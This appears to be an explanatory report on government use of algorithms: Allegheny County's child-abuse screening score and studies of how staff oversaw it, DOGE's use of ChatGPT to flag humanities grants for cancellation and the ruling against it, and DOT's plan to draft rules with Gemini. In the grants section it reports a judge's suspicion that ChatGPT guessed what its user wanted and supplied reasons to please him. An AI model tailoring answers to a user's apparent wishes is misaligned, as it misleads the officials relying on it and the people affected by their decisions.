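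High and low scores change the default decision. If the score is 18 or more and at least one child is under 16, the screener sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the default to "investigate". Staff need a supervisor's approval to dismiss the report. The county used to call this a mandatory screen-in, although it was never strictly mandatory. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, the default is to dismiss the report. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

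### What the score leaves out, and who set the rules

Removal from home is an imperfect proxy for serious harm, because some children suffer harm that never reaches a judge, and removals depend on how caseworkers and judges treat families. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) cites research from Michigan by Baron and co-authors, which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children who faced the same potential for maltreatment. If Allegheny's records contain a similar pattern, a model that predicts removals accurately will reproduce it, even though race is not one of its inputs.

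The data behind the score is also incomplete. A family that has relied on public services has a longer file than one that paid for private help, and the score does not reflect what the caller said about the present incident. *Pennsylvania County's Family Screening Tool Allegedly Exhibited Discriminatory Effects*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, summarises an analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which found higher scores for households with disabled residents. The score does not estimate whether an investigation would help the child. A high risk of removal is a reason to look closely at a family, but the county has to decide how much intrusion that risk justifies.

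The department's leadership made most of these choices and, by the county's account, drove changes to the thresholds and defaults with input from front-line staff and data analysis. Parents had less influence. Stapleton and co-authors held seven discussion groups about such tools with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers. They were mostly negative about the tools and wanted affected families to have more say. The county's review responded that their concerns "did not appear justified", much as Amsterdam's project manager dismissed the benefit recipients on the Participation Council.

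The tool is still in use, according to the Allegheny County DHS web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which now describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". In July 2026, Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom helped build the tool, still described the predicted outcome as court-ordered removal. Calling this outcome "harm" hides the gap between removal, which is a proxy, and what the public cares about.

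Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado use tools similar to Allegheny County's. Oregon stopped using its tool and California abandoned plans for one, both partly over concerns about race. According to a 2021 ACLU survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

### When the tool showed the wrong scores

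From August 2016 until December 2017, a fault caused some database queries to return zeros for families that did have a record, so the tool showed some screeners the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used the fault to study how staff responded to wrong scores, which no one could ethically test on purpose. They recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff saw and did. They excluded cases in which staff had no choice, which left 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's launch.

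The tool influenced which reports staff investigated, although the share they investigated was about 45% both before and after its introduction. Among cases that should have received the mandatory label under the tool's own rules, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

Screeners also used their own judgment. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose score was too low for investigation, compared with about 30% of the rest. Investigators, who did not know the scores, later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. The screeners had apparently noticed real trouble in the call or the files that the displayed score did not reflect.

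Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake, which is a small difference. Some of the mislabeled families might have been investigated anyway, because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Below the highest scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that staff discounted scores that were too high.

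The comparison is also limited because the recalculated score is only what the model would have produced without the fault, so agreement with it does not prove that a decision was right for the child. Screeners worked around many wrong scores, but this did not lead them to detect the fault, which lasted more than a year. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have detected it if the screen had shown the inputs.

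### Workers, the tool and racial disparity

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) compared staff decisions from 2016 to 2018 with what would have happened if every child with a score of 15 or more had been investigated, based on the tool's score alone. The gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points under that rule, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions using the tool.

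Shortly before the paper's presentation, the county told the researchers that they had worked from unsuitable files and sent them new ones. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities**"*, repeated the work with these results:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
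|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

The main finding held, but the hypothetical policy may make the tool look worse than necessary, because it would have meant investigating 58% of all children, considerably more than staff did. Investigating only the children at the mandatory level would have produced a gap of 11.7 points, still larger than the gap among staff. Staff already had a gap of 7.8 points before they had the tool (first row), so on these figures they mostly kept the tool from widening the gap and did little to reduce it.

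The new data also reversed the result on accuracy. The tool was more accurate than the staff in the first analysis (51.0% to 46.5%) but less accurate in the second (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues could not conclude which was better. They also doubted that the comparison was fair, since staff were not trying to predict removals or new reports.

Interviews with 13 screeners and supervisors suggest that staff narrowed the gap by looking at the whole report and discounting old records they considered irrelevant. In a blog post about the study, GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, quotes a worker who thought a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* views the same evidence less favorably and argues that a tool meant to improve workers' decisions has given them the extra work of correcting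 it.

### Did decisions get better?

The newest evaluation, by Rittenhouse and colleagues, is more favourable. It compared discretionary reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report that involved a Black child than one that involved only white children. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points, or 65%, among the highest-risk reports. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports over a decade, while Stapleton and colleagues counted children over about three years, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

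The racial gap in removals within three months also fell, by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. That estimate is statistically weaker, since it is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

The researchers then measured errors, counting a dismissed report as a false negative if a court removed a child from the home within six months. Such cases fell from 3.0% to 2.7% of reports involving Black children and from 1.5% to 1.2% of those involving white children. Investigations that did not lead to a removal fell slightly in both groups overall, but they rose among the highest-risk families. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a needless investigation does. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefits very probably outweigh the harms, partly because an investigation may lead to help for the family.

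There are reasons to be cautious about these findings. A family that staff investigate can no longer count as a false negative, so investigating more high-risk families reduces false negatives even if the investigations achieve nothing. The larger fall for white children suggests that the tool added high-risk white families to those being investigated, and a county can close a racial gap this way without investigating fewer Black families. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool and still work with the county.

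An evaluation that the county commissioned from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince of Stanford University had broadly similar results. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024) reports that staff became more likely to investigate high-risk children and less likely to investigate low-risk ones. The racial gap in investigations fell by about a third, but this change was not statistically significant. The study measured the tool together with other policy changes, and part of its follow-up period fell during the pandemic.

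Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the gain in equality to the high-risk default. This complicates the county's assurance that the tool only informs professional judgment, because the effects are strongest where the software sets the default and staff need permission to change it. A person still has legal authority over the decision, but the county has made it easier to accept the default than to override it.

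A score can have effects even without a default decision attached to it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a field experiment in Colorado that randomly assigned whether child-protection workers could see a score. Access to the score reduced hospital stays for child injuries. It also narrowed the racial gap in investigations, but among low-risk children, whereas in Allegheny the gap narrowed mainly among high-risk children. Only 4% of the children in the Colorado system were Black, so the result on race may not carry over to a county where half of all reports involve a Black child. Still, random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than any before-and-after comparison.

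Elsewhere, risk scores have had very little effect on decisions. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examines verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they explained it away as based on old data or lacking context, and seldom changed their decision. They did not object in principle to such tools. In an office like this one, people keep control, but the public may be paying for advice that caseworkers rarely use.

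### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead a person to miss a problem because the system did not flag it, or to act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject useful advice after seeing the system make a mistake. Reviewing earlier research, De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most findings of automation bias come from tasks such as flying a plane or diagnosing a patient, where a correct answer exists at the time. Aversion appears more often when people forecast human behaviour. Time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias worse, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

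In controlled experiments on public decisions, people have not simply obeyed machines. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. The second, with 904 participants, confirmed this but found selective adherence: people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned, whether it came from a machine or a person. The third, with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, found neither a preference for the algorithm's advice nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, and if so, that alertness may fade.

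Selective adherence can defeat the purpose of human review even when the reviewer is fully active. An official who overrules half of all scores looks independent, but may be accepting unfavourable scores about minorities and rejecting favourable ones. Albright found a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such pattern in how staff responded to the mandatory label.

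Language models add a difficulty because they give persuasive reasons along with an answer. In a randomised trial by Qazi and co-authors in 2025, doctors who had received training in AI made less accurate diagnoses when a language model's advice contained planted errors than when it contained none. The trial did not study welfare officials, but the doctors had the expertise and freedom to disagree with the advice.

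### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Many rules on government algorithms rely on human oversight, including Canada's directive and the EU's AI Act. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents, including some about the Allegheny tool. The mildest rules restrict decisions made solely by machine. Others require that officials keep the discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and the strictest require that human review be "meaningful".

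Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask, such as spotting a wrong prediction or judging how far to trust a system. The second flaw follows from the first. If lawmakers believe that a human check makes an algorithm safe, they will allow algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. Vendors and agencies can then blame the person doing the check when something goes wrong.

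Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages, rather than removing the human and leaving the machine to decide. First, an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review this justification, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has democratic approval. An algorithm that violates basic rights or does not suit the task would fail at the first stage, whoever was supervising it.

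The Allegheny evidence is the best reply to the first flaw. Screeners there caught many wrong scores and kept the tool from widening the racial gap. But Green's claim is about reliability, and staff who investigate 57% of falsely flagged cases do not reliably correct the tool's errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a person can have roles other than correcting errors, such as explaining a decision, treating the affected person with dignity or bearing responsibility for the outcome. They want lawmakers to specify which role the person is meant to fill. This would be useful, but it does not resolve Green's second point, because an agency can still present a person who is there to take the blame as a safeguard against mistakes.

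Green's proposal also has problems. The Dutch parliament approved the SyRI system with little debate, so a vote guarantees scrutiny only if the people voting understand the system and have time to examine it. Evidence on human oversight is also hard to get before a system is in use, since the best studies of Allegheny depended on years of real decisions. A limited trial with an end date would fit the proposal better than a single approval. Even so, Allegheny's long-lasting fault supports the main idea, because somebody had to check the system as a whole and screeners with a queue of calls were poorly placed to do it.

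### When review has worked

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the working conditions in Allegheny, so their explanation for the screeners' success is an informed but untested judgment. They stress that staff could hear the allegation and open the original records, which were still correct when the tool misread them. A reviewer who sees only the score can do little more than approve it, because discovering that it is wrong requires separate information. An official asked to proofread a regulation drafted by AI may be closer to that position than to the screeners'.

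Staff also used their power to disagree with the tool, dismissing about a fifth to two fifths of the cases it had marked for investigation, depending on the period and on whether one counts children or reports. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives the highest figure, 39% of flagged reports over two years. But in interviews by Kawakami and co-authors, which the county's own review describes, some screeners said they felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of going against it. They did not know which data went into it, and some reran the tool with altered details to work out how it behaved.

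Because the county did not show investigators the score, they provided a second opinion that the score could not directly influence. But Rittenhouse and colleagues report that screeners did not normally learn what happened to the families they had referred for investigation or dismissed, so they had little chance to find out when they had been right to overrule the tool.

The last condition is experience, which may be the hardest to preserve. The first users had learned to assess families without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers' decisions were closer to the scores than those of senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. Call screening has high staff turnover, so an office that does not teach new workers to judge cases without the score will gradually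 lose the experience that made oversight work.

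## Cancelling US humanities grants with ChatGPT

In spring 2025, two US government employees used ChatGPT to help choose which humanities grants to cancel, without having read any of the applications. Allegheny's screeners, by contrast, could hear the allegation and open the family's records before they accepted or overruled a score. Over three days in April, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants already awarded by the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that supports research, museums, archives and teaching.

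Federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful. Her ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), draws on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to give the fullest account of how staff chose which grants to cancel.

### How staff chose the grants

NEH normally awards grants slowly. Outside experts review each proposal, staff make a recommendation, and a council of private citizens advises the chair, who decides. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of cancellations, where the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

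In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since President Biden took office in 2021 and rated each one's connection to these subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, then took over. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government or managed grants before.

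Before he first met NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for a list of keywords, or "Detection Codes", that included "gay", "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "melting pot". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", labels he later admitted were subjective.

He then used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those that NEH staff had rated "not applicable". According to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which later sued, his spreadsheet contains 1,162 short project summaries that he submitted to ChatGPT. McMahon found that the summaries came from NEH's spreadsheet, but Schuessler (2026) reports in *DOGE’s AI tool leads to sweeping humanities cuts* that the two men pulled them off the internet.

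With each summary, Fox asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", without defining DEI. He told it to "respond factually in less than 120 characters", or about 20 words, and to begin with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. Fortune (2026) reports another instruction, which the ruling omits, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". Some of the recorded answers contain these phrases, so either ChatGPT did not follow the instruction or Fox added it partway through.

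These are three of the projects for which ChatGPT answered "Yes":

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust | It deals with gender-based violence and gives a voice to marginalised people |
| Digitising fragile recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | Sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity, equity and inclusion |
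| *How the City Became Plastic*, a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes | The industry swayed city officials, "impacting waste management and infrastructure codes" |

McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to satisfy him. This is plausible, but nobody tested it, and ChatGPT did answer "No" for some grants. The wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any work on history or culture could be said to relate "at all" to DEI. The form of the answer may also have mattered, because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end. Unless it reasons before replying, a model that opens with "Yes" has chosen its answer before giving a reason.

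Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name a grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He pasted the answers into the lists he sent to NEH's acting chair, Michael McDonald, without telling McDonald where they came from. On 1 April, McDonald wrote that grants should continue where the stated reason showed no link to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an email account outside NEH.

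The lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. McMahon puts the cuts at over $100 million, DOGE claimed on social media to have saved $163 million, and Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* puts the cuts at $175 million.

### What the administration delegated

An elected president set the goal. According to The Advocate, Fox testified that the executive order on DEI and wasteful spending "was the lens" for the review. But the orders hardly described DEI, as The Preamble's *ChatGPT Killed $100 Million in Grants* points out, so someone had to decide what the term covered. Fox struggled to define DEI under questioning (The Independent's *DOGE staffer who flagged grants to reject for ‘DEI’* (2026)) and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

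Defining DEI was itself a political decision. One cancelled grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed Black Americans after the Civil War. ChatGPT classified it as DEI because the massacre had affected Black civil rights. Fox agreed, since the film was "focused on a singular race", but McDonald did not. Both men were carrying out the same orders from the same administration, so the orders alone could not determine what counted as DEI.

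No senior official seems to have decided to use a model for this question. Techdirt's *Turns Out The DOGE Bros Who Killed Humanities Grants Are Kinda Sensitive* reports that nobody told Fox to use one. Fox needed only a chatbot and a spreadsheet, without the years of design, consultation and testing that went into Amsterdam's model.

The model may have affected the stated reasons for the cancellations more than the outcome. McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". McMahon counted 1,057 grants that the government had marked as DEI and cancelled for that reason alone, which leaves about 420 on the cancellation lists without the mark. If only about 40 grants survived, the government cancelled roughly nine in ten of those it had not linked to DEI. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list, so a "Yes" from the model ruled a grant out, though most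 grants with a "No" were cancelled too.

### How the process came to light

In the letters cancelling the grants, DOGE staff wrote that NEH was redirecting its funds to further the president's agenda. They did not mention ChatGPT or give recipients a reason specific to their grant. Even NEH's chief information officer told one recipient that staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

ACLS, the American Historical Association and the Modern Language Association sued on 1 May 2025. Eleven days later, several grant recipients and the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, brought a second case on behalf of everyone affected. In July the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025), where McMahon sits, temporarily blocked the cancellations. The court did not yet know that Fox had used ChatGPT.

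The government then gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, but none showed how staff had selected the grants. In December McMahon ordered the government to add what was missing and allowed discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The government produced about 3,700 more documents, including the keyword list and Fox's spreadsheet. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete.

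In July, McMahon thought the plaintiffs were unlikely to prove that DOGE had exceeded its powers, but they won on that point because of the emails and testimony obtained in discovery.

Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used the messaging app Signal, and some of their messages had already disappeared. McMahon declined to penalise the government for the loss, because the plaintiffs had won without the messages and had not shown that anyone meant to deprive them of evidence. Law360 reports that in March 2026 the court allowed the scholarly groups to put videos of the testimony back online.

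Fox asked ChatGPT to explain its answers, so each one came with a written reason, whereas the Dutch risk model gave officials only a score. If Fox had just skimmed the summaries and ticked boxes, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to show why a particular grant had failed.

### The grounds of the ruling

McMahon decided the case on 7 May 2026 without a trial, because she found no real dispute about the important facts. The cancellations fell on several grounds, most of which would stand if nobody had used AI:

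| Ground | What the judge found | How much it depends on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Congress gave power over NEH grants to its chair, but DOGE made the decisions | Not at all. DOGE would have lacked authority even if Fox had read every application |
| Free speech: viewpoint | The government cancelled grants because it believed they expressed DEI views | Little. The answers are evidence of the motive, which the government did not dispute |
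| Free speech: political association | The government cancelled grants because the Biden administration had awarded them | Not at all |
| Equal protection | The government sorted grants by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics | Substantially. The keywords did this too, but hundreds of ChatGPT's answers gave such a characteristic as the reason |

On equal protection, McMahon compared two projects for veterans. ChatGPT's output was "Yes" for discussions about the service of Chinese American veterans and "No" for a West Texas programme in which veterans would read war literature. She could find no difference in merit or waste that explained the two outputs, only a difference in the veterans' ethnicity.

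McMahon did not decide whether the cancellations were also arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a government may rely on a chatbot to decide which grants to cancel if it has the legal authority to cancel them and uses a lawful criterion.

### Whether a government can disown a model's answer

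According to McMahon, the government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. The passage she quotes from its brief makes a milder claim, that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out context and to "inform DEI rationale". She held that on either version there was no distinction between ChatGPT and the government, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers without meaningful review. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief full of invented citations and blames the AI that produced them.

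Her general rule is that when a government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". Without such a rule, an agency could use a model to draw distinctions that the constitution forbids the agency to draw itself. No one would be accountable for those distinctions either, because a court can question Fox and restrain his agency but cannot hold ChatGPT responsible.

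The objection that officials may not know what a model bases its answer on did not help the government here. Fox admitted he had done nothing to stop ChatGPT from discriminating by race, and he defended several of its answers under oath. The rule will be harder to apply to a system that gives a score without reasons. Claimants might then have no openly discriminatory classification to point to, and would have to show both unequal results and a discriminatory purpose, which is far more difficult. The rule also comes from a district court, so other judges do not have to follow it.

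### The government's case

The government first argued that the case belonged in another court. Grants resemble contracts, and the Tucker Act sends contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 favoured this view. Justice Barrett, who cast the deciding vote in the second, thought a district court could probably review the guidance behind a set of cancellations but not the cancellations themselves. McMahon replied that those cases did not involve constitutional claims like these, which the Court of Federal Claims has no power to hear. Her ruling is probably most open to challenge on this point, because the Supreme Court has not settled it.

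On the question of authority, the government maintained that DOGE had only advised and that McDonald had made the decisions. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". The government also relied on a regulation that lets an agency end a grant that no longer serves its priorities. McMahon thought the emails disproved McDonald's account, and noted that the regulation applies only "to the extent authorized by law".

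The government also argued that it need not pay for speech it does not want to support. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument in some cases, such as when Congress barred family-planning funds from programmes that offered abortion. But in that case Congress had set the limit itself. Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures and to give "particular regard" to underrepresented scholars, so DOGE was treating as a fault what the law encouraged.

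The argument with the widest appeal was that voters had chosen a new administration, which was entitled to reconsider spending, reward merit, end preferential treatment and cut waste. The government denied sorting grants by protected characteristics and said it therefore needed only a rational reason for its choices. McMahon agreed that a new administration may prefer other kinds of projects in future. But she found no evidence that anyone had compared the merit of these grants or identified a better applicant who had lost out. A 20-word answer from ChatGPT about a grant's summary does not measure the grant's merit.

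### The remedy and the position in late 2026

McMahon declared the cancellations void and ordered the government to withdraw the letters and notify every recipient. The government may not cancel the grants again on the same or similar grounds, or use the cancellations as a basis for spending the money elsewhere. She did not order it to pay. A lawyer for the plaintiffs, quoted by the Authors Guild, welcomed a ruling "reinstating the more than $100 million", but recipients who remain unpaid may have to bring a separate claim in the Court of Federal Claims.

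The scholarly groups also have their own appeal. McMahon had dismissed their claims about the closure of NEH programmes and cuts to its staff in 2025, and ACLS (2026) announced that an appeals court would hear argument on the closures on 29 May 2026. In August, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* still listed the writers' case as ongoing.

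Courts are also ruling on the same questions in other grant cases. In August 2026 an appeals court ruled against a mass freeze of Biden-era grants at the Environmental Protection Agency and other agencies, but held that courts could not force the agencies to pay (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump’s mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). A judge in Massachusetts has ruled that agencies may not use a standard grant clause to cancel awards that do not match new priorities. In October the administration asked that judge to suspend the decision while it appeals (Law360, *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal*).

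## Drafting regulations with Gemini at the US Department of Transportation

A federal regulation binds everyone it covers, often for decades, whereas the cancelled humanities grants mainly affected their applicants. In January 2026 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that the US Department of Transportation (DOT) planned to write regulations with Gemini, Google's large language model. The department is responsible for the safety of aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals.

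### How a federal rule comes about

Congress often sets a goal by statute and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. An agency writing a pipeline rule, for instance, has to decide how much operators must spend to make an explosion less likely, and engineers can't determine that from data alone.

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) governs how agencies make most rules. Staff study the problem and draft a proposal, which contains the proposed text for the Code of Federal Regulations and a preamble that gives the agency's reasons and evidence. The preamble is usually much longer than the regulatory text. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House, reviews the more important drafts. The agency then publishes the proposal, takes public comments, and issues a final rule that explains its choices and answers the significant comments. People harmed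 by the rule can challenge it in court.

A court reviewing a regulation decides whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary" or "capricious", not whether the court would have chosen the same rule. Lawyers call the standard the agency must meet reasoned decision-making. The leading case, *State Farm* (1983), concerned DOT itself, which had dropped a requirement for automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars without considering whether to require airbags alone. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* quotes the Supreme Court's list of failures from that case: relying on factors Congress did not intend the agency to consider, ignoring an important aspect of the problem, or giving an explanation that contradicts the agency's evidence or is too implausible to reflect expertise.

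Staff can use a language model at each stage: to look for rules worth changing, summarise research, draft the text and preamble, estimate costs, sort the comments and draft replies to them.

### The department's plan

In December 2025 more than 100 DOT employees, including division heads and senior lawyers, watched a demonstration of Gemini. One of them told ProPublica that the presenter said Gemini could handle 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that it seemed to be missing the text for the Code of Federal Regulations, which is the rule itself rather than the reasons for it.

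The presenter also reportedly called most of what goes into preambles "word salad". That view is risky for an agency, because courts look in the preamble for the agency's reasoning.

At a meeting in January, DOT's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, a process that can now take months or years. According to notes of the meeting, Zerzan said the department did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. "We want good enough," he said, adding, "We're flooding the zone." What counts as good enough depends on how much risk of error is acceptable, and passengers and people who live near pipelines would bear much of that risk.

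The presenter was not very worried about false statements in Gemini's drafts, because staff would catch them. One employee understood this to mean that their job would be to "proofread this machine product". But since President Trump returned to office, DOT has lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, DOT's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having "a high school intern" write the rules, and warned that people would get hurt.

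Zerzan called DOT "the point of the spear" of a wider federal effort. Two senior technology officials in the administration were sceptical of this, and one thought it was mostly marketing. However, an employee briefed on the matter said that DOT had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished in January.

Outsiders cannot reliably tell whether that rule has appeared since. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, writes that agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific rulemakings.

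### DOGE's plan to cut half of all rules

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a leaked presentation in which DOGE, the cost-cutting team behind the grant cancellations, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The software would draft the documents for lawyers to edit. According to Ascher and Lewis, DOGE expected to save 93% of the working hours and allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal to repeal a rule. It allowed a hundredth of a second of review for each public comment, or less than two minutes for 10,000 comments. By February 2026, OIRA had not received the large number of repeals that had been expected.

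DOGE associates at the housing department developed a related tool, the SweetREX Deregulation AI Plan Builder. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, describes it based on reporting by WIRED. Staff would use SweetREX to find sections of regulations that no statute requires and to revise them faster. It was still in development in August 2025, and its makers planned to offer it to other agencies.

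Whether a statute requires a rule is a poor guide to whether the public needs it. Congress often allows an agency to make a rule without requiring it to, so a tool that flags rules no statute requires will also flag useful ones. An official could still keep those, but would have to go against a list of candidates for repeal.

Skerry reports that the government has disclosed little else about SweetREX. Democracy Forward, a legal organisation, sued four agencies in October 2025 for records about the tool and about AI in deregulation. The case was unresolved in spring 2026. Another group, Student Defense, sued the Education Department, also in October 2025, to find out how much the department used AI in rulemaking. Neither lawsuit challenges a particular rule, because the groups first need to find out where agencies used AI.

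### Sorting public comments

Agencies are more open about using AI to process comments, which can number in the thousands for a controversial proposal. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand (Government Executive, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*). Software now does this quickly and, in his view, rather effectively.

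Newer tools do more than sort comments by subject. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to label commenters as supporting, opposing or neutral, and DOT uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Agencies can use these labels to count opinions, but comments are not legally votes. An agency has to answer significant points, and one engineer who spots a flaw in a braking standard may matter more than 10,000 identical letters. A tool can therefore label every comment correctly and still fail to flag one that, if left unanswered, could lead a court to strike down the rule.

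Officials could also use such tools to screen out views they dislike. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, who spoke on the same panel, thought the DOGE employees who had searched grants for DEI could just as easily have ignored every comment that mentioned race or gender. There is no evidence that an agency has done this. Ascher and Lewis cite an appeals court's warning that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments, and relying on a model's biased summary could breach it for the same reason.

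The public can also use AI to comment on proposed rules. Skerry describes how the air pollution authority in Southern California rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it. If agencies also use models to read the comments, an organised campaign could fill the record with text that no person has written or read. Skerry wants ways to detect fraudulent comments, but does not want to stop people from using AI to edit their own.

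### The case for using a model

The best argument for using models is that rulemaking is slow. While staff spend years on a safety rule, people travel without its protection, and outdated rules stay in force because nobody has time to revise them. Staff losses make this worse. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher (2026) strongly criticizes DOT's plan but expects the next administration to have even more work and fewer staff, and thinks current models can help.

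A model can review the literature, set out competing positions, raise the objections an opponent would make to a draft, and improve the draft's prose. Ascher compares it to a junior lawyer or research assistant. Senior officials have always relied on subordinates who make mistakes, and they manage the risk with clear instructions and careful review. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, suggested in 2023 that they use AI to find typographical errors, wrong cross-references and redundant rules. This seems a sensible place to start, because a person can confirm a wrong cross-reference in seconds.

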